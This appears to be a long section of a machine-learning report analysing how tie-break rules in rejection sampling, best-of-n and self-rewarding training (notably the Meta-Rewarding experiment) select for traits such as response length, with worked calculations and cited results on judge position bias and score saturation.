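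The main criterion counteracts the tie-break if outputs with the trait fail more often, but the trait can still become more common. Suppose 10% of outputs count in blocks and pass a quarter of the time, while the rest pass half the time. Choosing at random among correct solutions would cut block-counting to 5% of the training examples. With eight candidates and a tie-break that favours block-counting, its share rises to 18%, because the rule selects a block-counting solution whenever at least one passes. In this setup, a rare trait becomes more common as long as its outputs pass more than about one time in eight. If the model then used the less reliable method on new problems, its accuracy there could fall even though every training example was correct.

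The original policy can hold the trait back too. Yin and colleagues, whose recipe the first section described, sample from the latest model but start every fine-tuning from the original one. If training then moves the model halfway from its original mix to the selected mix, the trait gets stuck:

| After round | Full imitation | Transfer rate ½, continuing from the latest model | Transfer rate ½, restarting from the original |
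|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 81% | 43% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 91% | 52% |
| Many | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The last column also describes a model that perfectly imitates a training set with half selected outputs and half outputs from the original policy. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study this kind of mixing when outputs are selected by score, and find that the average reward still ends up above its starting level. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, prove that repeated best-of-n without mixing converges to a policy optimized only for the ranking. When each round mixes the original policy back in at suitable rates, the limit also includes a penalty for moving away from that policy.

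A low transfer rate only delays the takeover. A fixed anchor can prevent it, though the anchored trait in the table still ends at five times its original share.

### Pressure rises with the pass rate

In practice k isn't fixed, because tied sets grow as the policy improves. If the policy generates n solutions and each passes with probability p, the number that pass follows a binomial distribution.

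For a trait with many values, such as length, the winner's percentile among correct outputs is a convenient measure of selection. If the rule keeps the shortest solution, the 100th percentile is the shortest possible correct output. Choosing at random gives an average percentile of 50. The percentiles of m correct solutions are m random points between 0 and 100, which divide that range into m + 1 gaps of equal average size. The highest point, which is the winner's percentile, is therefore 100m / (m + 1) on average.

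The remaining step is to average this over the possible values of m, leaving out prompts with no correct solution. For a binomial count M, the average of 1 / (M + 1) is [1 − (1 − p)^(n + 1)] / [(n + 1)p]. Since m / (m + 1) equals 1 − 1 / (m + 1), the mean percentile, written as a fraction, is:

{1 − [1 − (1 − p)^(n + 1)] / [(n + 1)p]} / [1 − (1 − p)^n]

With n = 8 and p = 0.25, the top line is 0.589 and the bottom 0.900, which gives the 65th percentile. At p = 0.9, it is the 88th. The table adds the one-round result for a yes-or-no trait that starts at 10% and has no effect on correctness:

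| Chance that a solution is correct | Mean percentile of the winner | Selected outputs with the 10% trait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 | 12% |
| 25% | 65 | 20% |
| 50% | 78 | 34% |
| 90% | 88 | 53% |
| 100% | 89 | 57% |

Selection compounds faster over several rounds if the pass rate p rises. Under full imitation with p constant at 25%, a trait that starts at 10% reaches 20%, 38% and 61% in three rounds. If p instead rises from 25% to 50% to 90%, the trait reaches 20%, 58% and 99.7%. A test run on an early, weak model would therefore underestimate how strongly the same script selects for the trait later.

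Prompts vary in difficulty, so it is better to apply the formulas to each tied set than to an average pass rate. *Aryabhata* reports the exam-question counts needed to do this. Even with only four candidates per question, a tie-break that kept one correct solution would have had a sizable effect. If it had kept the solution scoring highest on some trait, the chosen solutions would have averaged the 75th percentile for that trait. If it had favored a trait found in 10% of correct solutions, 30% of the training examples would have had it.

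A developer who wants a trait but not this acceleration can draw two correct solutions at random and apply the tie-break only to those. This keeps k at 2 whenever at least two solutions pass. Under full imitation, the trait would still rise from 10% to 57% in three rounds.

### Why a tie-break is not a small weight

A tie-break decides which correct answer is kept when several score equally, so treating it as a preference with a very small weight can understate its effect, even though it looks minor in code and can never make a wrong answer beat a right one.

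Solutions in the tied set have equal scores, so the tie-break rule alone determines their order. Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-N depends only on how outputs rank, so changing the scores without changing their order has no effect. If the rule prefers shorter solutions, one that is a single token shorter wins as surely as one that is a thousand tokens shorter.

Adding a small bonus to the score may select less strongly than a tie-break, depending on how the recipe uses the score. Suppose a script gives each correct solution 1 point, subtracts 0.001 per token and takes the maximum. Among the five correct solutions in the running example, it picks number 3, with 95 tokens, and it makes the same choice at 0.0001 per token. When the score is pass/fail and the script takes the maximum, the small bonus is equivalent to the tie-break.

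With graded scores, the choice between solutions can depend on the weight of the length penalty. The reward model in the first section gave solution 2 a score of 0.91 and solution 3 a score of 0.90. Solution 3 is 115 tokens shorter, so it wins only if the penalty is above about 0.00009 per token. A tie-break with a near-tie threshold of 0.05 would pick solution 3 even if it were only one token shorter.

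A bonus is weak when selection responds to the size of a score difference. Ferbach and colleagues analyse such a rule, in which a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Outputs with equal scores have equal chances, so in their idealised model, with unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution, the relative shares of those outputs never change. Repeated rounds lead to the original policy restricted to its top-scoring outputs. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends this to curators with different tastes and recovers the same limit when the differences disappear. (With finite samples, chance adds drift, which a later section takes up.)

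A bonus of 0.1 for the trait increases its share slowly. In the limit of many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of the trait by e^0.1, or about 1.11. Starting at 10%, the trait reaches 13% after three rounds and half after 22. The hard tie-break with four tied outputs took three rounds to reach 99.9%.

Both kinds of selection also correspond to maximising a reward with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. For Ferbach and colleagues' rule with many candidates, the penalty's strength after t rounds is 1/t. For best-of-N, Sessa and colleagues give 1 / (N − 1). With k = 4, this is 1/63 after three rounds (N = 64) and about one in a million after ten. The two rewards are on different scales, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds under best-of-N and only as 1/t under Ferbach and colleagues' rule.

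Reinforcement learning can make a small bonus act almost like a tie-break. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each output. If every output is correct and rewards are pass/fail, all advantages are zero. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes how a tiny discount for length changes this. The rewards now differ slightly, and dividing by their equally tiny standard deviation makes the advantages as large as if the rewards differed widely.

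In the running example, suppose the five correct solutions are the whole group and a fixed amount per token is subtracted from their rewards. Solution 3 then has an advantage of +1.09, and solution 5, the longest, has −1.76. These values are the same for a penalty of 0.001 per token as for 0.000001, because the penalty scales both the difference from the group mean and the standard deviation, and so cancels. Adding a small constant to the standard deviation, as some code does, shrinks the advantages when the penalty is extremely small. In a group with five correct and three wrong solutions and no length penalty, a correct solution gets +0.77 and a wrong one −1.29. Length therefore affects the advantages in the first group as much as correctness does in the second.

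*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) proves a similar cancellation for length penalties on wrong answers and avoids it by removing those penalties. *Learning When to Think* keeps the discount but stops dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences stay small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing the division in training. This improved both the quality and the variety of outputs when the reward was graded and noisy, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. Rejection sampling takes the maximum, which ignores the size of the difference, so the developer has to change how the script selects because there is no division to remove.

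## Ties in a model that judges itself: the Meta-Rewarding experiment

The calculations so far assumed that the scorer stays the same from round to round. When a model scores its own outputs, training changes how it judges as well as how it writes, so it can also change how often outputs tie. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, July 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind with an explicit rule for near-ties. Its model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small and old by 2026 standards, but the experiment is still useful here because it compares several settings of the rule inside a training loop.

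### One model in three roles

The experiment builds on self-rewarding, a method that Weizhe Yuan and colleagues published earlier in 2024, in which one model both writes responses and marks them. Each round used 5,000 prompts:

1. The model wrote seven responses to each prompt.
2. It marked every response eleven times, using a rubric that awards up to five points. The average of the valid marks became the response's score.
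3. A script picked one high-scoring and one low-scoring response for each prompt.
4. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on winners. DPO also needs a loser, so a tie-break can act at both ends of the ranking.

Wu and colleagues gave the model a third role, the *meta-judge*. For each prompt, they took the response whose eleven marks varied most. The model compared its written judgments of that response two at a time and decided which applied the rubric more accurately. The best and worst judgments formed a second set of DPO pairs. These trained the model as a judge in the first two rounds, and the last two rounds used only pairs of responses.

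AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a statistical correction for answer length, the final model won 39.4% of comparisons, up from 22.9% for the original model. A self-rewarding baseline with the same near-tie rule but no meta-judge won 35.5%.

### The shortest good response and the longest bad one

Model judges tend to favour long answers, and earlier self-rewarding models had written longer responses with each round. To counter this, Wu and colleagues treated all scores near the top as equal. If Smax and Smin are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the tied set contains every response that scores between

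(1 − ρ)Smax + ρSmin and Smax

and the rule chooses the shortest of them. The setting ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value puts more responses in the tied set. A mirror rule picks the rejected response, which is the longest one scoring between Smin and (1 − ρ)Smin + ρSmax.

Suppose seven responses have these scores and lengths:

| Response | Score | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2,400 |
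| B | 4.5 | 2,100 |
| C | 4.3 | 1,500 |
| D | 4.1 | 1,300 |
| E | 3.9 | 2,600 |
| F | 3.8 | 1,700 |
| G | 3.6 | 1,900 |

With ρ = 0.4, the upper threshold is 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 4.2, so A, B and C tie and the rule chooses C. The lower threshold is 4.0, so E, F and G tie and the rule rejects E. D is the shortest response, but its score falls between the two thresholds. C is 1,100 characters shorter than E, whereas ρ = 0 would have trained the model to prefer A over G, which is 500 characters shorter than A. However, raising ρ to 0.4 reduces the score difference between the chosen and rejected responses from 1.0 to 0.4.

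The tolerance is a share of the prompt's range of scores, whereas the near-tie threshold in the second section is based on the judge's noise, so the two can give different results. If a single mark has a standard deviation of 0.8, as in that section's example, an average of eleven marks has a standard error of 0.24, and two averages must differ by about 0.67 to be distinguishable from noise. By that standard, D ties with A and would win. If the scores instead ran from 2.0 to 5.0, ρ = 0.4 would treat 3.8 and 5.0 as equal, although the difference is well outside the noise.

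If all seven scores are the same, both groups contain every response, and the formula pairs the shortest with the longest. Training on such a pair teaches the model to be brief but gives it no information about quality. The paper does not specify whether the script kept these pairs.

### What the rule did to length

To test the rule, Wu and colleagues varied ρ in the fourth round:

| Method | ρ in round four | Mean length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
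|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding baseline | 0 | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| Self-rewarding baseline | 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-rewarding baseline | 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0 | 2,212 | not reported | not reported |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0.3 | 2,127 | not reported | not reported |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0.35 | 2,067 | not reported | not reported |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0.4 | 2,003 | 39.5% | 39.4% |

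Response length falls at every step in both methods, so the near-tie rule changed what the model wrote. However, raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 shortened the baseline's responses by 12% and Meta-Rewarding's by only 4%, so a developer can't expect the same value of ρ to have the same effect in a different recipe.

The ablation is good evidence that the rule controls length but weak evidence that it improves the answers. In the baseline, the raw win rate fell by about four points as responses became shorter, while the length-controlled rate rose by about one. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, which could explain the fall. The rise may be chance, since a simple win rate of 35% over 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

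The rule may also have been less essential than the paper suggests. The baseline used ρ = 0 for its first three rounds, with a filter in the first round that dropped pairs whose chosen response exceeded 2,500 characters. Its mean response length rose only from 1,943 to 1,967 characters over those rounds. Meta-Rewarding used ρ = 0.32 in rounds two and three, but its mean length still grew to 2,064 characters before ρ = 0.4 brought it down. The researchers also stopped training at different points in different rounds, which may have affected length too.

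The ablation covers a single round, so it can't show whether the effect compounds as the previous section calculated. It also has no arm that chooses at random from the tied set, so the published results can't separate the effect of preferring short responses from the effect of relying less on a biased judge. A judge that favours long responses usually gives its top score to a long one, so random choice would also shorten the chosen responses. In the example, the top group averages 2,000 characters and the bottom group about 2,070. With random choice, the chosen response would go from an average of 500 characters longer than the rejected one to about 70 shorter, which is roughly a third of the change that the actual rule produced.

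A smaller ambiguity arises at ρ = 0, which Wu and colleagues describe as purely score-based, even though their formula would still pick the shortest response when several tie for the top score.

### A growing preference for the first judgment

The meta-judge read two judgments in one prompt, so its verdict could depend on their order. When both judgments gave the response the same score, it picked the first one 47.8% of the time at the start and 87.8% after one round of training. When the scores differed, the rate rose from 41.1% to 56.2%.

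The meta-judge's preference for the first judgment grew as a side effect of training the model in its other two roles, responding and judging, which use the same weights. The code did not favour the first judgment. It showed each pair in both orders and gave less weight to wins in whichever position won more often. Two judgments that each won when shown first came out level. The code then combined the results into a rating for each judgment and broke equal ratings at random. The training pairs contained responses and judgments but not the meta-judge's verdicts, so no training example directly rewarded picking the first.

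The meta-judge's growing preference for higher scores may explain why its position preference grew most among ties. Before training, it chose the judgment with the higher score 63.0% of the time, and one round later, 97.7% of the time. A meta-judge that relies almost entirely on scores has little other basis for choosing when they are equal, and may fall back on position. But no experiment changed one preference while holding the other fixed, so this explanation remains a guess. The reported figures are also not fully consistent. If the higher score won 97.7% of comparisons and every pair appeared in both orders, the first judgment could have won at most 52.3% of comparisons between different scores. The score and position rates therefore probably come from different sets of comparisons.

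Showing each pair in both orders prevents a position preference from choosing the winner, but it doesn't reveal which judgment is better when the meta-judge picks a different winner in each order. If the first judgment wins 87.8% of equal-score comparisons, this must happen for at least three quarters of those pairs. The published averages imply that about 40% of all comparisons were between judgments with equal scores. Wu and colleagues report that position bias hindered further improvement in the third round.

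The model scored responses one at a time, so the position preference affected the choice between them only indirectly, through the training of the judge.

### Position as a tie-break in other judges

Many recipes ask a judge to compare responses side by side. In those recipes, position can directly decide which response the model learns from.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested how judges handle near-ties. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked several judges to compare the two similar answers. Most judges favoured the answer shown first. Later studies found that the direction varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when pairs of summaries were shown in both orders, Claude-Haiku-4.5 picked whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs and whichever came first for only one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards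 the second (273 to 27), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to neutral (68 to 38).

Meta-Rewarding started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is particularly unreliable at comparing answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's two verdicts did not match for 76.2% of the pairs, compared with 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

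Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found that the order of the candidates affected verdicts more when the candidates were closer in quality, based on over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges. The most capable judges gave the same verdict at least 95% of the time when they saw an identical prompt again, so the effect of order was not random noise. However, Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap using the judges' own win rates and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. Many inconsistent verdicts therefore make a pair look close in quality, so part of the relationship comes from how the gap was measured.

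In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) avoid that problem by measuring the gap with human ratings. They tested six judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for ease of reading, and on 200 student essays. In both collections, every judge was less consistent on the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps than on the quarter with the largest. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, kept its verdict on 66% of the closest pairs of school texts and 96% of the widest. Its inconsistent verdicts favoured the first text 97% of the time for school texts but only 3% of the time for essays. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge who favours one position on one task will favour it on another.

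Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm, because confusing two nearly equal texts barely changes the overall ranking. Their results support this for rankings. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs of school texts and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well. They also note that a judge can rank well while using length to settle close pairs.

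But when a model is trained on the winners, settling thousands of close pairs in favor of the same trait can change the model, even if each choice barely lowers quality. A judge's position preference can have this effect if the script sorts the candidates by length or puts the greedy output first, because the judge then favors a certain length or the greedy output. If the script shuffles the candidates, the preference amounts to a random choice.

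### Rising marks and more ties

The judge's mean score in Meta-Rewarding rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of judge training. Wu and colleagues measured it on responses from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the rise reflects more lenient scoring rather than better responses. The meta-judge's bias toward high scores probably caused much of this change, since it selected lenient judgments as training examples.

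Responses are harder to distinguish when their scores cluster near the maximum. Suppose seven equally good responses each receive eleven marks, and every mark is either a 4 or a 5. If the mean mark is 4.5, two or more responses tie for the top score on 34% of prompts. This rises to 40% at a mean of 4.7 and 77% at 4.9. The trained judge gave marks such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric called for whole points. These fractional marks make exact ties rarer, but the scores are still close together.

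The paper doesn't report how often the judge tied, but its results allow a calculation. It gives the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on about 170 pairs of responses in two forms, one that counts a tie as half right (A) and one that leaves ties out (W). The share of ties is therefore (W − A) / (W − 50%). After round four of Meta-Rewarding, W was 59.54% and A was 57.44%, which gives 2.10 / 9.54, or 22%. The same calculation for every round gives:

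| Judge | Ties, Meta-Rewarding | Ties, self-rewarding baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Before round one | 17% | 17% |
| After round one | 10% | 18% |
| After round two | 23% | 22% |
| After round three | 23% | 4% |
| After round four | 22% | 5% |

By the end of training, the Meta-Rewarding judge tied more than four times as often as the baseline, whose training included no judgments. GPT-4 had picked the same winner in both orders for these pairs, so many of the tied responses probably did differ in quality. But ties became rarer in Meta-Rewarding's first round, and after round two the baseline had nearly as many as Meta-Rewarding. Saturation is a reasonable explanation for the final difference, though one run of each method isn't enough to establish it.

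Later work found that the responses also become harder to separate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran plain self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the training pairs. The score difference between chosen and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. If the judge's noise stays about the same, chance decides more of the choices. Still, the model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.0% before self-rewarding to 19.7% after four rounds. To restore the difference, the researchers took rejected responses from the initial model whenever those scored lower, and dropped pairs with equal scores. In each round, they also trained a temporary next version of the model and used its best response as the chosen one if it scored higher than the current model's best. With both changes,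 the win rate reached 29.4% in two rounds. Changing only the rejected responses gave 19.7% after two rounds and 29.1% after four.

Saturation is more harmful when the judge can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own accept-or-reject verdicts for school mathematics problems, in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Almost every candidate would then tie as "accepted", and about four in five of the tied answers would be wrong, so the tie-break would affect accuracy as well as style. The problem was much smaller when the model could reason step by step and was usually right. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's reduced the share of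 wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%.

Position preference reappeared in newer models, but in the opposite direction. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, trained Qwen3-8B on its own side-by-side comparisons and reversed the order of the responses in half of them. Without the reversals, the judge came to prefer the second response, and the length-controlled win rate ended at 54.0% instead of 59.9%.

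Ou and colleagues also reran Meta-Rewarding on Qwen3-8B as a baseline for their own method. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 54.7% in the first round, then fell to 52.5% by the fourth. They skipped the initial training that taught the original model to judge, which may account for some of the difference from the 2024 result.

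## Choosing the longest or the shortest tied output

Meta-Rewarding chose the shortest of several responses with nearly equal scores to offset a judge biased toward long ones. A program that checks final answers has no such bias, but many recipes that use one keep the shortest correct solution anyway. One can also argue for keeping the longest.

### What each rule is meant to achieve

The case for the shortest solution is that much of a long one adds nothing. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, studied this in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview for 2 plus 3, it solved the problem thirteen times in 901 tokens. The first solution had taken 39. They then sampled ten responses to each problem in a maths training set, discarded the wrong ones, and compared the shortest with the longest:

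| | Shortest correct response | Longest correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 1,051 | 2,259 |
| Separate solutions in the response | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Share of tokens up to the first correct answer | 70% | 46% |
| Share of tokens in solutions with a new strategy | 80% | 66% |

More than half of a typical longest response came after the model had found the right answer, and about a third of it repeated a strategy.

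Choosing the longest solution may help because repetition can teach the model to check its answers. A second look is wasted when the first answer was right, but it can correct a wrong one. If every training example stops at the first answer, the model may stop checking. Chen and colleagues shared this concern and designed one version of their training data to keep a second solution. Long solutions also tend to spell out more steps, which may make them easier to learn from.

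### Selecting an answer is a different problem from selecting training data

Developers choose by length when picking one answer to give a user, picking training examples once, or picking training examples in every round. The most striking results in favour of short outputs come from the first case, when nobody yet knows which candidates are correct.

In *Open Thoughts*, a project on training data for reasoning models, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses per question and compared ways of choosing one. On AIME 2024, a 30-question American competition for high-school students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's shortest response was right on 66.67% of the questions and its longest on 36.67%, a gap of nine questions. The average response was right 55% of the time, and a majority vote was right on 76.67% of the questions.

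Short responses did well here because so many of the long ones had gone wrong. This model's correct responses averaged 7,817 tokens and its incorrect ones 18,198. The same comparison for four models, on AIME and on GPQA Diamond (198 hard multiple-choice science questions), shows that the advantage of the shortest response shrinks with that difference:

| Benchmark | Model | Extra length of incorrect responses, in tokens | Lead of shortest over longest, in points |
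|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | OpenThinker-7B | 10,551 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10,381 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2024 | s1-32B | 2,433 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Sky-T1-32B | 1,525 | 3.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,588 | 7.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | OpenThinker-7B | 1,301 | 5.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | s1-32B | 173 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Sky-T1-32B | −15 | −1.5 |

For Sky-T1-32B on GPQA, incorrect responses were no longer than correct ones, and the shortest response had no advantage. (The GPQA results need some caution, because the paper reports majority votes far below the average accuracy there, which is unusual.)

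The average lengths in the table mix easy and hard questions. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, reported a similar advantage for shorter responses with larger models. They generated 20 responses to each question and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. On three maths competitions, a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 63.4% with the shortest chain of thought, 47.7% with a random one and 28.9% with the longest. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 71.1%, 68.9% and 56.7%.

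This doesn't show which correct solution to train on. Suppose that, of the eight solutions to the counting problem in the first section, the three wrong ones had 380, 450 and 520 tokens. Without an answer key, choosing the shortest solution gives a correct one, while choosing the longest gives a wrong one. A training script with an answer key removes the wrong solutions first, so both rules give a correct one. Any advantage of one rule over the other must then come from what the model learns from a short correct solution compared with a long one.

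When the check is weak, as with multiple-choice questions, length may still carry some information about the quality of the reasoning, though these experiments didn't measure this.

Hassid and colleagues also tested length as a tie-break. Their method takes a majority vote among the first few responses to finish, and if two answers have equal votes, it picks the one with the shortest chain. On the Nemotron model, this beat a random choice, and picking the longest chain did worst. The result may not carry over to tied solutions in a training set, because those all have the right answer, while at most one of the answers tied in a vote can be right.

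### Training once on short, long or random solutions

Hassid and colleagues ran the more relevant experiment too. They took 1,000 questions from an existing dataset called S1 and had QwQ-32B answer each one ten times. From these answers they built three training sets, with the shortest, the longest or a random response to every question, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on each set. The maths columns average the same three competitions as before:

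| Model | Responses in training set | Maths accuracy | Tokens per maths question | GPQA Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Random | 56.3% | 17,729 | 62.5% |
| 32B | Longest | 56.0% | 18,094 | 63.7% |
| 32B | Shortest | 57.9% | 16,706 | 64.8% |
| 7B | Random | 18.2% | 24,686 | 39.1% |
| 7B | Longest | 16.8% | 25,586 | 38.5% |
| 7B | Shortest | 18.0% | 23,256 | 40.3% |

Training on the shortest responses cut the tokens used on maths by 5.8% in both models, and training on the longest increased them by 2% to 4%.

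The effect on accuracy is less clear. The 32B model gained 1.6 points on maths over the random set, but the 7B model gained nothing. With 90 maths questions and 20 answers to each, the standard error of a difference from answer sampling alone is up to about 1.7 points. The 32B model also gained 2.3 points on GPQA, about twice the corresponding standard error, but the paper reports only one training run per set, so it can't show how much the result varies between runs.

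Some of the gain may come from correctness rather than brevity. Hassid and colleagues describe no check that the chosen responses were correct. Their results show that QwQ-32B's short chains are right more often than its long ones, so the set of shortest responses probably had fewer wrong answers. A tie-break among correct solutions would not produce this benefit.

Guha and colleagues tested length selection on a larger scale, again without checking correctness. DeepSeek-R1 answered each question 16 times, and they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the eight shortest responses, the eight longest, or a random half. Each training set had 31,600 examples. The table gives the average score on benchmarks from the same field as the training data, with standard errors:

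| Field | Eight shortest | Eight longest | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 63.7 ± 1.1 | 63.9 ± 1.4 | 64.8 ± 0.9 |
| Code | 26.5 ± 0.5 | 26.9 ± 0.4 | 25.1 ± 0.5 |
| Science | 47.5 ± 0.4 | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 48.8 ± 0.7 |

Training on the short half of the responses worked about as well as training on the long half in all three fields. In code, both did better than the random half, which is hard to explain by length because the two rules select opposite lengths. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation, since the standard errors come from repeated evaluations of one trained model and don't include those differences. Keeping eight of 16 responses is also much less selective than keeping one, and a stricter rule might have shown a difference.

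Selection by length had a larger effect outside the field of the training data. The two models trained on code scored almost the same on code, but on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond one scored 47.3% and the other 36.7%. The paper is inconsistent about which model scored higher. In its table of results, it is the model trained on short responses, but in the text describing a follow-up experiment, it is the one trained on long responses. In that follow-up, Guha and colleagues added science examples to both training sets, and both models scored 52.7%.

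Chen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the situation in this report, because the model trained on its own outputs and they removed the wrong ones first. They fine-tuned QwQ-32B-Preview on its shortest correct response out of ten and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy went from 93.0% to 93.2%, a difference of one problem. Average length fell by only 2%, from 2,408 to 2,360 tokens, even though the selected responses were 27% shorter than the model's greedy responses to the training problems. The method in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which also trains on the shortest correct solution, cut length by 12%, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models and settings.

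Chen and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on random or longest correct responses, so their result shows that choosing the shortest did no visible harm on MATH500, but not that it was better than any other choice. The recipe that *Concise-9B* attributes to the Kimi developers, which keeps the shortest correct response out of eight, needs the same comparison.

Selecting by length had a much stronger effect when it was also used to choose the losing response. Chen and colleagues tried three methods that train on pairs, with the shortest correct response as the winner and the longest as the loser. These methods shortened the model's responses by 16% to 22%, with accuracy between 91.6% and 94.0%. Direct preference optimization, the method used in Meta-Rewarding, gave the highest accuracy of the three and shortened responses by 20%.

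### Whether brevity removes self-correction

The main objection to choosing the shortest output is that hard problems need checking, which takes tokens. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) gives examples of failures from both too much and too little reasoning. In several, a model reached the right answer and then abandoned it after further reasoning. In another, a model wrote that it would search systematically but accepted its first attempt without verifying it.

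Two experiments by Guha and colleagues seem to support the objection. In the first, they used words such as "wait" to find and remove self-reflection in 12,000 training examples. The model trained on the result scored 5% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for one trained on the full examples. But the average example shrank from 11,593 tokens to 328, so the procedure removed almost all of the reasoning along with the checks. In the second, they kept the reflection but dropped every example longer than 8,192 tokens, and the AIME score fell to 22%.

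The second result has a different explanation. Long examples mostly belong to hard questions, so a fixed length cut-off removes hard questions from the training set and also makes the set smaller. A tie-break compares solutions to the same prompt, so it keeps every hard question that has a correct solution and drops only the longer solutions.

Hassid and colleagues divided the maths questions into three groups according to how often each model solved them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's correct answers averaged 4,900 tokens in the easy group and 14,400 in the hard group, but within each group they were shorter than its incorrect answers. Correct reasoning chains also contained fewer words that signal a change of direction, such as "but" and "wait". For most models, this held even among chains of similar length.

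The pattern does not hold for the hardest third of the GPQA questions, as the objection implies. On those questions, none of the four models had correct answers that were shorter on average than incorrect ones. For QwQ-32B, correct answers averaged 11,100 tokens and incorrect ones 10,600. The differences are small, but choosing the shorter response was not safer on these questions.

Comparing within a prompt also doesn't guarantee that the rule is harmless. Suppose a policy checks its work on half of its attempts at a hard problem. It is right 80% of the time when it checks and 40% when it doesn't, and solutions with a check are always longer. Its overall accuracy is 60%. The developer draws eight candidates and trains on one correct solution, and the model imitates its training data perfectly:

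| Tie-break | Training examples without a check | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest correct | 83% | 47% |
| Random correct | 33% | 67% |
| Longest correct | 2% | 79% |

The table shows a calculation with assumptions chosen to make the effect large. The prompt is the same in all three rows and every training example is correct, yet the shortest rule lowers accuracy and the other two raise it. Solutions that skip the check enter the tied set only when they are correct without it. If checking made the model more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, the ranking would reverse.

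The dispute depends on whether the steps that a short solution leaves out make a correct answer more likely. A developer can estimate this from a log of all candidates, including wrong ones, by splitting each prompt's candidates into a shorter and a longer half and comparing how often each half passes. The developer then averages the difference separately over easy and hard prompts. If the longer half passes more often on hard prompts, the shortest rule is likely to discard useful steps there. The comparison can mislead if a solution's length is only loosely related to how much checking it contains.

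Chen and colleagues tested directly what happens when training removes the check. Instead of whole responses, they cut responses off at a chosen point and used the results as winners in training pairs:

| Winning response in training | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Shortest whole response | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| Cut after the first correct solution | 91.0% | 1,016 |
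| Cut after the second correct solution | 92.8% | 1,331 |

Keeping the second solution, which is often just a check of the first, recovered most of the lost accuracy for about 300 tokens. The direction of this result fits the objection, but the last two rows differ by nine problems out of 500, which could be chance.

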